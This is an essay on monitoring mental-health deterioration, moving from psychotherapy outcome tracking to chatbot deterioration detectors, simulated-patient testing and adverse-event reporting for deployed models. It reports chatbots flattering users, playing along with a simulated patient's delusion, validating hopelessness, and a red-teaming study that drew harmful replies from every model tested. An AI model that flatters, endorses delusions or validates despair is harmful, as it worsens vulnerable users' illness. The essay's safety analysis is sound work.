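In 2005 Corinne Hannan and colleagues asked 40 therapists, half of them trainees, to judge after each session for three weeks whether the client was worse off than at the start of therapy and whether the client would end therapy worse off. The therapists knew the purpose of the study, the questionnaire that would be used to measure deterioration, and the usual rate of deterioration, about 8%. *Presidential address* (Lambert, 2007) reports that among 550 clients, the therapists predicted three deteriorations, were right about one, and missed 39 others. An algorithm that used only questionnaire scores identified 77% of the clients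 who got worse, though it also produced many false alarms. *Top 10 Things Learned After Two Decades of Tracking Client Treatment Progress* (Lambert, 2016) gives the algorithm's figure as 85% and adds that a trainee made the one correct human prediction.

The therapists correctly judged 16 clients to be worse off than at the start, but they didn't take this as a sign of how therapy would end. Many therapists expect clients to feel worse before they feel better. This often happens within a session of exposure therapy, but seldom over weeks. Lambert reports that clients rarely become reliably worse before they improve.

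The comparison slightly favoured the algorithm, because the same questionnaire was used both to make its predictions and to judge the outcomes. But one correct prediction out of 40 is so poor that the algorithm would probably have done better in a fairer comparison too.

### From a questionnaire to an alarm

*Routine outcome monitoring* means measuring a patient's symptoms at regular intervals and warning the therapist when progress is worse than expected. In Lambert's system, the patient spends five to ten minutes before each session answering the OQ-45, which has 45 questions about symptoms, relationships, work or study, and satisfaction with life. Higher scores are worse, and a change of at least 14 points counts as reliable.

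Software then compares the score with an expected recovery curve. Lambert's group built the curves from the records of 11,492 patients, sorted by first score into 50 bands of at least 220 patients each. Suppose a student starts at 80, and people who started there typically score 70 by the fourth session. If she scores 72, the therapist sees a green message and carries on. The message is yellow if she is doing worse than about 85% of similar patients, and red if she is doing worse than about 90%. The yellow boundary is roughly 14 points above the curve, so a score of 86 would probably cross it. A therapist who compared that score only with her first one would see a rise of six points and might not think it unusual.

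The last step is to work out what has gone wrong. Some systems give the therapist a decision tree and extra questionnaires about possible obstacles. *Why do patients go off track?* tested several such obstacles and found that suicidal thoughts, low motivation and life events predicted trouble in the following sessions, while social support and the quality of the relationship with the therapist did not.

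### What the alarms achieve

Lambert pooled five trials with more than 4,000 patients in total. Four of the trials randomly assigned patients to monitoring with or without feedback. The table covers only patients who triggered an alarm, or would have if someone had been checking.

| What happened after the alarm | Ended therapy reliably worse | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was told | 20% | 22% |
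| The therapist was told | 15% | 33% |
| The therapist and patient were told | 13% | 39% |
| The therapist was told and used the problem-solving tools | 8% | 45% |

In the first row, only a fifth of the flagged patients ended up worse, so four in five alarms were wrong as predictions of deterioration. But 58% of the flagged patients hadn't reliably changed, so most of the false alarms were for patients whom therapy wasn't helping. Feedback about patients who were doing well made little difference.

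Most of this evidence came from one university clinic and from the group that developed the questionnaire. The benefits look smaller in the wider literature. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a meta-analysis of 58 studies in which feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations overall and 0.17 among patients who were off track. That is about one point on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 6. Feedback also reduced dropout, by about three patients in every hundred if a quarter would otherwise have left.

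Some analyses are less favourable still. *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* cites an analysis of 12 studies that found an average effect of 0.10, which the researchers could no longer detect at follow-up. *Comparing counselling alone versus counselling supplemented with guided use*, the protocol for a trial with university students, cites an analysis of 17 trials that found no significant difference in symptoms. Many of the trials are weak, and most used the same questionnaire to give the feedback and to judge its success. Patients who see their score every week may learn to answer the questionnaire differently.

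Feedback may have done harm in one trial. Van Oenen, Schipper and colleagues (2016), in *Feedback-informed treatment in emergency psychiatry*, studied people in Amsterdam whom doctors, relatives or the police had referred during a crisis. Those in the feedback group rated their well-being before each session and the session itself afterwards, and discussed both ratings with the therapist. At six weeks they had improved by 0.31 standard deviations, against 0.56 with usual treatment. By three months there was no clear difference. De Jong and colleagues mention other studies in which feedback had no benefit or possibly did harm in severely ill patients, so measuring deterioration may help least the people whose deterioration matters most.

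A warning that someone is getting worse probably isn't enough by itself. In a trial by Jaime Delgadillo and colleagues, off-track patients did better if their therapists could see risk signals than if they couldn't. But the therapists who saw the signals had also learned how to resolve obstacles to progress, with help from supervisors. Other studies found no benefit from signals alone, and suggest that a warning without advice can be demoralising.

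### The same steps with a chatbot

The questionnaire would be the easiest of these steps to copy. A chatbot could offer volunteers the PHQ-8 every two weeks and use the reliable change index to separate real decline from measurement error. It should also ask how they are managing at work and at home. *Deterioration in mental health*, a study of patients' own descriptions, found that getting worse involved a loss of functioning and an overwhelming sense of depletion, and concluded that symptom scores alone can't capture these.

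Most users won't fill in a form every fortnight, so a company might also look in their conversations for signs such as more self-blame, fewer mentions of other people, the same question asked every night, and use that gradually moves from the evening into the early morning. Each is weak evidence about one person. In the ChatGPT histories that Sehgal and colleagues collected, for example, people with depression talked late at night only somewhat more than others did, so a rule based on that difference would mostly flag night-shift workers and students.

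Detecting deterioration remains difficult even with richer data, such as electronic health records. In *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records*, clinicians rated 64% of a model's predictions as useful in some way, but only 17% as valuable for identifying that a patient was getting worse.

Bad behaviour by the chatbot may be easier to detect than deterioration in the user, because all the evidence is in the transcript. In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) built a detector for six harmful patterns, such as a chatbot that keeps validating hopeless remarks without offering another view. On average across the six, 73% of its warnings were correct and it found 68% of the cases. But the researchers chose the 150 test segments so that every kind of failure appeared. Failures are presumably rarer in ordinary conversations, so a larger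 share of the warnings would be wrong. The researchers also recommend adding up signs of risk across sessions, so that a chatbot doesn't treat the tenth mention of despair as routine.

Expected recovery curves are harder to apply to chatbots, because most users aren't in treatment and have nothing in particular to recover from. The natural substitute is to compare each user with their own past. This would distinguish a cheerful person who starts writing gloomily at 2 am from someone who has always done so. But a personal baseline fails if the user was already ill when they signed up, and one that updates every week will miss a slow decline because the baseline declines too. The company should keep the first month's measurements for comparison. It would also have to recheck every baseline after a model update, since people may write differently when the chatbot's answers change.

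In a clinic, an alarm that a patient is getting worse goes to a therapist, who can change the treatment plan. With a chatbot, the obvious recipient is the model talking to the user, but that model may be part of the problem, as Gemini was when it played along with a simulated patient's delusion. A separate system should therefore receive the alarm and be able to change the model's instructions.

The chatbot could first change its style. It might stop inviting the user to retell painful events, ask more concrete questions, and leave any role-play. It could also ask for an explanation, as the clinical tools do: "Your last three check-ins were lower than usual. Has something happened, or have these conversations been making things harder?" A bereavement calls for different help than a bad pattern of chatbot use. If the conversations seem to be the problem, the chatbot could suggest a break.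 Monitoring in clinics usually led off-track patients to attend two or three more sessions, but more conversation is a poor remedy for someone who already talks to a chatbot until dawn.

The strongest response to deterioration is to offer help from a person. GET.ON, now called HelloBetter, already does this in its online courses for depression and stress in Germany. Etzelmueller, Heber and colleagues (2024), in *The Evaluation of the GET.ON Nationwide Web-Only Treatment Service*, describe 851 people who used the service between 2015 and 2017. Users filled in questionnaires about depression, stress and sleep, and a psychologist recommended a course within 24 hours. Most had some access to a human coach. If someone mentioned suicidal thoughts, the coach contacted a supervisor and replied to what the person had said, including crisis numbers and instructions for finding a therapist. The service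 referred people whose symptoms got worse to more intensive care.

Of the 289 people with a final depression score, 11 (3.8%) had deteriorated. There was no control group, so this is weak evidence on whether the referrals helped. But it shows that a service with no face-to-face contact can arrange places to refer people. A company with millions of users in a hundred countries would find this much harder, and there is hardly any experimental evidence to guide it. *Randomized controlled trial on feedback-informed internet-delivered psychodynamic therapy for adolescents with depression* aimed to test risk alerts in online therapy but couldn't recruit enough participants.

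### A million users and 58,500 alarms

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's 1,000,000 users are deteriorating. A detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of the other users (its specificity). Both figures are better than any detector described above has achieved.

true alarms: 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000

missed: 0.10 × 10,000 = 1,000

false alarms: 0.05 × 990,000 = 49,500

About 15% of the alarms are correct, which is only slightly worse than the figure of about 20% in Lambert's clinics. But a false alarm takes much less work to handle in those clinics, because the therapist is about to see the patient anyway and needs only to look at a graph and ask a few more questions. If the chatbot company gave each of the 58,500 people a half-hour call with a clinician, the calls would take 29,250 hours, or a week's work for 1,170 clinicians who each spend 25 hours a week on calls.

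A second check would reduce false alarms. Suppose that before calling anyone, the company sends a short questionnaire to everyone who sets off an alarm, and that it confirms 80% of the true cases and wrongly confirms 10% of the others. That leaves 7,200 true alarms and 4,950 false ones, so 59% are now correct and the calls take about 6,000 hours. This assumes that everyone answers and that errors in the two checks are unrelated. If only a third answer, the company reaches 2,400 of the 10,000 people who are getting worse.

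Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If a detector runs every week, wrongly flags 5% of the people who are well each time, and makes independent errors, 46% of them will get at least one false alarm within 12 weeks (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). In practice, errors would tend to fall on the same people, such as a novelist who drafts bleak dialogue with the chatbot every night. Fewer people would then get a false alarm, but some would get one nearly every week.

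As with crisis warnings, the first response should therefore be small and gentle. Telling users that their mental health appears to be declining might frighten some of the 49,500 and would annoy the novelist.

### Consent and people who leave

Patients who fill in the OQ-45 know they are being assessed, but chatbot users may not know that a company is scanning their messages for signs of illness. If they don't, the company is creating a health record without their consent. That record could embarrass a user if it leaked in a data breach, or if a court ordered the company to hand it over during a divorce. A user with delusions of being monitored, such as a woman who thinks her neighbours listen through the smoke alarm, would also really be monitored, though by the company.

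Asking users for permission to monitor them solves part of this problem, but those who refuse may include the people most at risk. Monitoring everyone by default reaches more of these people but may lead them to disclose less. In the Reddit posts that Barkhuff read, people with OCD asked a chatbot questions partly to hide those questions from friends and parents.

Chatbots already adjust their replies to the current conversation. A reasonable compromise is to allow this but require explicit consent before a company stores a deterioration score, tracks it over months or shows it to a person. Users could also decide, while they are well, what should happen if they get worse. A man with bipolar disorder might name his sister as the person to contact if he stops sleeping and starts planning to remortgage his house. He could set the terms, including whether he may cancel the arrangement during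 an episode.

Some users will stop using a chatbot without explanation, which makes it hard to tell whether they got worse. Only 47.6% of GET.ON's participants finished every module, and about two-thirds had no final depression score. If one in ten of those without a score had deteriorated, the overall deterioration rate would have been about 8% instead of 3.8%. A therapist can telephone a patient who stops coming, but a chatbot message such as "We haven't heard from you lately" looks much like any other app's attempt to win back a customer. It might also draw back someone who left because the conversations were hurting them. With the user's permission, a company could send one short questionnaire a month after they leave, with a list of human services and no link to the chat.

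### Who has to act on an alarm

In 1969 a student at Berkeley told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

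The ruling rests on a therapist's relationship with a particular patient and is about violence towards others, so it doesn't settle what a chatbot company owes a user whose mood has been sinking for six weeks. But the phrase "should know" matters here, because companies that are liable only for what they actually knew have an incentive not to look for deterioration. A company with a good detector collects thousands of warnings that it may later have to explain in court, while a company that never looks can say it didn't know. A duty to look, in proportion to how the product is used, would remove that advantage. The duty would be greatest for makers of companion and therapy chatbots, because they invite people to confide in their products.

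Companies have already had to decide when to alert others about a user. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might report imminent threats against others to the police after human review, but that it was not reporting cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month it introduced parental controls that can notify a parent when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. A notification may save a teenager's life, but it may also go to the parent the teenager was writing about.

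GET.ON's participants were anonymous, so a coach could write to them but would have had difficulty sending an ambulance. Anonymity is a minor problem when deterioration is slow, because the person usually needs a referral and some encouragement to use it. The company should decide how it will respond to alerts before it switches the detector on, because unread alerts don't help users and leave proof that someone could have known they were getting worse.

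### Simulated patients with a memory

Companies can use simulated users to look for some of these problems before any real user is at risk. Most such tests cover one conversation, so they can't show slow decline. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) created 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems and followed them through up to four weekly sessions.

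Gemini 2.5 Pro simulated each patient and scored ten of the patient's states from 1 to 5, including hopelessness, craving and the feeling of being a burden. After each message from the chatbot, it generated the patient's interpretation, updated the scores, recorded a reason and chose a way of coping before replying. Between sessions, it wrote a journal of the patient's week and determined whether anything bad had happened, such as a relapse, a quarrel or a suicide attempt, and how much the patient blamed the therapy. The next session started from the patient's resulting state.

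The researchers tested four chatbots, a deliberately cruel one, and an official booklet about drinking that the patients "read" in instalments. Every patient abandoned the cruel chatbot after one session, so the method can at least detect terrible care. ChatGPT with minimal instructions had the fewest adverse outcomes, 217, and the booklet had the most, 489. ChatGPT with detailed instructions for a standard alcohol therapy had 362, but only one of its patients died by suicide, compared with three for the version with minimal instructions.

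That last result is a reason to distrust the rates. In real trials, people who worked through written modules on a screen deteriorated less often than people who got nothing. It is hard to believe that a government pamphlet does more harm than Character.AI's "Psychologist", which agreed with one simulated patient that his mind was a "torture machine" and called this an excellent metaphor. Leaving out the cruel chatbot, 13 of 150 simulated courses of treatment ended in suicide within about four weeks. No real clinic for people with alcohol problems has a suicide rate close to that. The model was given a list of ten bad outcomes and told to select plausible ones, which may have encouraged it to find some. The study also had no untreated group, so it cannot show how many patients would have got worse anyway.

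Nine people with clinical experience or training rated the simulated patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5. They read only first sessions and the week that followed, so their ratings don't cover the later decline. The patients' answers to standard questionnaires also matched their assigned traits very closely (0.97 for hopelessness), but the model had access to the assigned scores when it answered. The match shows that the model can play a part consistently, which is useful, but it doesn't show that real people change in the same way.

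Steenstra and colleagues rightly argue that some findings hold even if the simulated patients are unrealistic. A chatbot that calls a suicidal person's mind a torture machine has failed, even if that person is simulated. Simulations are good for finding such failures and for comparing two versions of a chatbot with the same patients. They give poor estimates of how often real users will come to harm, especially when the simulated client is trying to cause a failure. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) kept revising their simulated clients' approach to get the chatbot to do something harmful, and nearly always succeeded with all eight models they tested.

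Developers could also test the detector on simulated patients. Because a simulated patient's hopelessness score is recorded after every message, developers can check how many sessions pass before the detector responds to a rise. They can't do this with real users who never fill in a questionnaire. But the detector may learn to recognise despair as language models write it. One of the clinicians complained that a simulated patient sounded "like a dramatic Disney movie", whereas a real man in the same state might type "fine, just tired" and ask for help with a spreadsheet.

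## Adverse-event reporting for deployed models

A company can learn from monitoring that one user is getting worse, but someone has to collect accounts of harm and look for a pattern to find out whether a new model version is making many people worse. Medicine has done this for drugs since the 1960s. Psychotherapy has never had an equivalent system, and its researchers were slow to record harm even in trials, where recording it is easiest.

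### What therapy trials left out

Jonsson, Alaie and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting of harms in randomized controlled trials of psychological interventions*, examined 132 trials published in 2010. Only 28 (21%) showed any sign that the researchers had monitored harm to individual patients, and only four described both the adverse events and how the researchers had collected them. Reporting has since improved. *Adverse events in psychotherapy randomized controlled trials* (2023), a review of 85 trials with 14,420 participants, found that 60% explicitly reported harmful events. It concludes that more than one participant in ten can expect an adverse event, but for most of these events nobody had established whether the treatment contributed.

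Duggan, Parry and colleagues (2014), in *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials*, looked at publicly funded trials in the UK. None of the 14 completed trials of psychological treatments mentioned an adverse event in its final report. A reader can't tell whether nothing bad happened, nobody noticed, or somebody noticed and left it out. Many of the trial plans that did list adverse events had borrowed the list from drug research. Birth defects appeared in 39% of them, while only a few mentioned self-harm or distress.

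The same paper gives an example of what better counting can achieve. In 2012, a committee monitoring a British trial of education and problem-solving for people with personality disorder noticed more overdoses, self-harm and suicide attempts in the treated group. Unlike the researchers, the committee could see who was getting the treatment. Nobody could rule out that the treatment was responsible, so the trial stopped recruiting. Duggan and colleagues believe no UK trial of a psychological therapy had stopped for that reason before.

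### From a suspicion to a warning label

Suppose a nurse notices that a patient on a new painkiller has turned yellow. In the UK, she can report it to the Yellow Card scheme, run by the medicines regulator, the MHRA, even if she only suspects that the drug is the cause. Patients can also send reports. Staff then code each description with a standard term, such as "jaundice", so that a computer can count it with similar reports. Coding loses some detail. When New Zealanders taking an antidepressant complained of a "foggy brain", the closest category in the national database was "fuzzy head" (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020, *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*).

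An assessor next considers whether the drug caused the jaundice, checking whether the jaundice began after the first dose, whether it cleared when the patient stopped the drug, and whether she also had hepatitis. One case is seldom enough to establish the cause, so the regulator searches the database for a *safety signal*, a pattern in reports that suggests harm and calls for investigation but does not prove a cause.

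The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and national regulators handle drug safety signals in six steps: detection, validation, confirmation, prioritisation, assessment and recommendation. Validation means checking that the evidence is good enough to justify more work. The recommendation can be to do nothing, ask the manufacturer for a new study, add a warning to the leaflet or urgently restrict the drug, as EMA's *Signal management* explains.

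Few potential safety signals are confirmed. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that European regulators reviewed more than 26,000 in six years, validated 563 and confirmed 465. Many of the others were already listed in the product information. Anyone running a reporting system for chatbots should expect a similar proportion of potential signals to go unconfirmed.

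### Events worth reporting

A reporting system for chatbots would need its own list of events, or it would repeat the mistake of the trials that looked for birth defects. The plan for a recent therapy trial, *Efficacy of blended digital and face-to-face psychotherapy compared to enhanced psychotherapy*, offers a starting point. It lists seven serious events: death, attempted suicide, deliberate self-injury, drug poisoning that needs medical treatment, a threat to life, an unplanned hospital stay and lasting disability. Therapists in the trial also record less serious "events of special interest", such as suicidal thoughts. They go through a checklist at set sessions, so the record doesn't depend on patients volunteering information.

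For chatbots, the events of special interest should be based on the harms chatbots seem likely to cause. They would include new or stronger delusions, stopping medication, losing contact with friends or family, compulsive use, repeated reassurance seeking, and a "memory" that first appeared during a conversation. Dülsen and Baumeister (2024), in *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents*, separate new symptoms from a worsening of old ones. That distinction is useful because a chatbot might worsen an illness far more often than it starts one.

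Each report also needs a severity grade, so that staff read the most urgent ones first. One possible scale is:

| Grade | Meaning | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distress that passes within a day or so | A user feels rejected after an abrupt refusal | Code and count |
| 2 | Effects that last more than a week or disrupt sleep, work or relationships | A user seeks the same reassurance every night and keeps arriving late for work | Code, count and read a sample |
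| 3 | A dangerous decision, or symptoms that need urgent treatment | A user stops psychiatric medication | A clinician reads the report within two days |
| 4 | Death or a threat to life | A user attempts suicide | A clinician reads the report the same day, and the company tells a regulator |

The grade describes what happened, regardless of its cause. A suicide attempt is grade 4 even if the chatbot had nothing to do with it. *Digital Adverse Events*, a proposal for monitoring harm from conversational AI, also covers bad outcomes that follow the use of a system, whether or not the system caused them. It classifies these outcomes by type, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and the system's features.

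### Who reports, and what they know

Relatives and friends should be able to report adverse events, as should users, clinicians and the companies themselves. Suppose a man with bipolar disorder talks to a companion chatbot every night for three weeks, comes to believe he is a prophet and stops taking his lithium. He doesn't report this because he is happy about it, but his sister does. A doctor can then supply a diagnosis, and the company can supply the logs. If only companies could report, the system would share the weakness of Linden's checklist for therapists, which works only when the person responsible for the treatment notices the problem.

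A user's sister, his doctor and a journalist may all report the same incident. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a guide to finding signals in drug reports, recommends removing duplicates before analysis. A case number from the app would help identify them, since later reporters could quote it.

The sister is unlikely to know which model her brother was using. The company should fill in the exact version and date, because a product name isn't enough. "GPT-4o" meant one thing before the flattering update of April 2025 and another thing after it. The record should also show:

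- whether the chatbot kept memories between conversations, and what it had stored about him
- any character or custom instructions he had set up
- how many hours he used it each week, and for how many months
- whether a separate safety filter replaced any of its replies

When one company builds an app on another company's model, both need the report, because the app maker may have written the character the model plays, but only the model's developer can retrain it.

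The transcript is the most valuable part of the record because it shows exactly what the chatbot wrote and when. Drug regulators have nothing like it, and a patient may misremember when she took a tablet. The transcript is also extremely private, so the brother should decide whether anyone reads it, and his sister can't consent for him. Until he is well enough to decide, the company could preserve the transcript without letting anyone open it.

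### Adapting Linden's questions

An assessor using Linden's scheme would list the lost sleep, the belief and the missed lithium as unwanted events, and then judge whether the chatbot caused them. That depends on what happened first. If the user stopped the lithium first, that alone could have brought on a manic episode, and his nightly conversations might be a symptom of it. If the chatbot told him on day nine that prophets don't need lithium, and he stopped on day ten, the chatbot is much more likely to have contributed.

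Drug assessors also ask whether the problem went away when the patient stopped the drug. That test works badly for severe chatbot cases, because people who go into hospital usually stop using the chatbot and restart their medication in the same week, and either change could explain their recovery.

The database should keep every event except those that clearly had another cause, because forty cases that are each "possibly related" to the model may point to a faulty update. Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues counted only events "definitely related" to treatment, which is acceptable in a study of how common side effects are but too strict for surveillance.

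Linden's last question, whether the therapist delivered the treatment correctly, doesn't fit a general-purpose chatbot. A workable substitute is to ask whether the reply broke the developer's own published rules for the model. If it did, the developer has a fault to fix. If the chatbot followed the rules and the man still came to harm, the rules may need to change. An outside assessor should make this judgement, because a company that publishes vague rules could easily say its model had followed them.

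### Forty reports out of two hundred

Suppose the database now holds 1,400 reports, and 200 of them concern one version of a chatbot, version A.

| | Mention delusions | Mention only other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| All other versions | 60 | 1,140 | 1,200 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the share of reports that mention delusions:

PRR = (40 / 200) / (60 / 1,200) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

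About 40 of the 200 reports about version A mention delusions, four times the share for the other versions. If the share were the same, only about 10 would mention them.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tested this method on the Yellow Card database. They counted a result as a signal if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the mix were the same, and a value of 4 or more would arise by chance a little less than 5% of the time. For version A it is about 58, so this is clearly a signal.

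A signal may still be false. Evans and colleagues found 481 signals for 15 new drugs. Of these, 70% were already known reactions, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses and 17% needed further investigation. Mistaking illness for a side effect would be a bigger problem with chatbots. If version A of a chatbot is popular with people who are prone to psychosis, perhaps because it plays mystical characters well, reports about it will mention delusions more often even if it handles them no worse than other versions do.

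A real signal can also disappear when unrelated reports increase. If version A had an unpopular personality and 300 more people complained that it was cold, delusions would account for 40 of 500 reports, or 8%. The PRR would fall to 1.6, below the threshold, even though the number of people with delusions had not changed.

### The same figure from a news story

Publicity could produce a PRR of 4 without any extra harm. Suppose version A has 168 reports, of which eight (4.8%) mention delusions, about the same share as for the other versions. A television programme then features a man who became deluded while using version A. Over the next month, 32 viewers report similar experiences, some from years earlier. Version A now has 40 reports of delusions out of 200, or 20%, about four times the share for the other versions.

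An increase of that size is realistic. In 2017 New Zealand moved about 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill and colleagues found that reports of side effects rose from an average of six a month before the news media covered the switch to 79 a month during four months of television coverage. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programmes had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24. The authorities said the medicines were pharmaceutically identical. The researchers attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect notice ordinary symptoms and blame the medicine, or feel worse because they expect to. Some patients may also have been reporting problems they had previously kept to themselves, and the database can't separate the two groups.

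Publicity doesn't always increase reporting. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* compared reports about 31 drugs before and after official American safety alerts. Reports increased for 11 drugs and fell or stayed the same for 20, with no clear change overall. An official notice to doctors probably prompts fewer reports than a television interview with a frightened patient. When publicity does increase reporting, it may also uncover real harm. Pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, can damage heart valves, but the French database had no reports of this until an official warning, after which it received 63.

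To check for this, investigators can recalculate the PRR using only reports that arrived before the programme. They can also see whether complaints that the programme didn't mention rose too, as MacKrill and colleagues did with dizziness and irritability. With chatbots, they can also read the transcripts of users who consent. A programme in June can't have influenced a conversation from March, even if the user reported it in July. They could then send the same messages several times to version A and to an older version, and count how often each one endorses the delusion. If version A does so no more often than the older version, publicity or the mix of users is the more likely explanation.

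### Reports per million users

Even an honest PRR describes only the mix of complaints. It can't show how common a harm is, because the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = amount of use × harm per unit of use × share of harms that people report

Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts of AI incidents are hard to interpret because they combine all three. Suppose version A has had 20 million user-months of use (a user-month is one person using it for one month) and the other versions have had 10 million in total. Version A then has 2 reports of delusions per million user-months, and the others have 6. Version A's users report delusions a third as often as users of the other versions, but its PRR is 4 because they report other problems at an even smaller fraction of the others' rate.

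*Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* notes that researchers often don't know how many people take a drug, but a chatbot company knows how many people use its model. The company should give the regulator monthly totals of users and hours for each version, split by light and heavy use, because an average dominated by quick questions about recipes would hide what happens to people who talk to the chatbot all night.

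Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, before counting anything, analysts specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which events to count and over what period. For example, an analyst could ask, "Among adults who talk to version A for more than an hour a day, how many stop prescribed medication each month?" The analyst then compares the trend in use with the trend in harm per use. If both are rising, the problem is "escalating". If use is rising while harm per use falls, it is "mitigating", although the total number of people harmed may still be growing.

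Their test case shows why the counting rules matter. They searched a public database of AI incidents for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two matching records, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which an automated count estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 records concerned individuals and three concerned safety tests, so nearly all of that total must have come from the other three, which summarised wider problems. One of these was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The totals therefore don't show that the harm grew five-thousandfold in a year.

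Databases built from news stories can also overstate what a source found. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* is a machine-written entry about the Danish study of psychiatric records. The entry treats the whole study as one incident and states that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health, which the study couldn't establish.

Reports also miss most harm. MacKrill and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than 10% of drug reactions reach a national database, and people who don't recognise a harm can't report it. Reporting is therefore best at finding sudden, unusual events, such as a cluster of users who stop their medication after an update. To measure dependency or reassurance seeking, a company would do better to question a random sample of users every few months.

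### When to restore the old version

The simplest way to look for a bad version is to compare the rate of serious reports before and after an update. If serious reports per million users double in the week after a release, the company should investigate. But new products tend to attract extra reports just because they are new, and other things may have changed that week.

Releasing the update to a random group of users first gives a much better comparison. Holidays and news stories then affect both groups about equally, at least if users can't tell which version they have. Suppose the old version has long produced an average of 10 serious reports a week per million users, and the company gives the new one to a random million. Even if the new version is no worse, the count will vary by chance. If the reports are independent of one another, the probabilities are:

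| Reports in a week | Chance if the new version is no worse | Chance if it doubles the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 5% | 84% |
| 20 or more | 0.3% | 53% |

The company could use both thresholds. At 16 reports it would pause the release, which does little harm, and have clinicians read the transcripts that users have agreed to share. At 20 it would restore the old version for everyone in the group unless the clinicians had found an innocent explanation. A lower threshold for restoring the old version would catch more bad updates, but it would also reverse more harmless ones and upset users who had got used to them.

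One report can be enough to warrant examination if its transcript shows the model telling somebody to stop their medication. The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of serious conditions that medicines often cause, and its staff examine reports of those conditions regardless of the statistics. The list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, and a list for chatbots should do the same. It should include advice to stop lithium but leave out low mood, which is so common that only a comparison of rates can reveal an excess.

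The company should set these thresholds before the release. Afterward, managers who have spent months on an update have an incentive to find 20 reports unconvincing. OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the April 2025 update before its release, but no such rule covered their concerns.

Weekly counts will miss a harm that takes three months to develop, so some users should keep the old version for longer. A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, because anybody can run a copy, and the developer can neither replace those copies nor count their users.

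### Proposals that already exist

Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that recognising AI-associated psychosis could help regulators such as the MHRA to log mental health harms from AI, much as they log the side effects of medicines. The Yellow Card scheme would suit this because it already takes reports about medical devices as well as drugs. But most chatbots aren't medical devices, so the MHRA would need a wider remit. Au Yeung and colleagues also acknowledge that a label centred on psychosis could obscure other harms. A reporting form that listed psychosis but not dependency would make this more likely.

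California's governor commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) for advice on the most capable AI models. The report recommends adverse-event reporting in general terms and notes that existing regulators could often act on reported events without new powers over AI. It also discusses which companies a rule should cover, with training compute and number of users as possible thresholds. For emotional harm, the number of users is the better choice, because a companion app with five million users can do plenty of damage with a small, cheap model.

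Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have suggested a more specific plan for medical devices that use generative AI. According to RAPS, it could include regular review of chat transcripts, error reports to the manufacturer and a central database. None of these proposals includes the usage figures needed to turn reports into rates. The framework by Mengesha and colleagues does include them, but most have to be estimated from public sources.

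### What the law required in late 2026

Existing laws cover parts of such a system, mostly for the products or events that matter least to an ordinary user.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical-device reporting | Mainly manufacturers of medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them | Chatbots that aren't medical devices; most slow or moderate harms |
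| California's companion-chatbot law | Operators of companion chatbots | From July 2027, a yearly count of crisis referrals and a description of safety procedures | What happened to the users; harms unrelated to suicide |
| EU AI Act | Companies responsible for "high-risk" systems, and developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Many lesser harms; any duty to combine or publish the reports |
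| California's SB-53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Harm to individual users |

The American device rule would be the closest match for a therapy chatbot, but there is little for it to apply to. As of November 2026, the FDA had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office.

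In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. The law firm Katten notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying general-purpose model as well as the manufacturer's own model. That would matter a great deal for a therapy app whose supplier updates the underlying model every few weeks. The FDA's paper contains 26 questions but creates no duties. As Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*, it is neither draft nor final guidance.

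California's count of crisis referrals will be easy to misread. It will rise if more users are suicidal, but also if the company improves its detector or starts showing a helpline number after every sad remark. A company whose chatbot never detects users in danger would report zero. The count would be easier to interpret alongside the number of users and the results of an independent check for missed cases.

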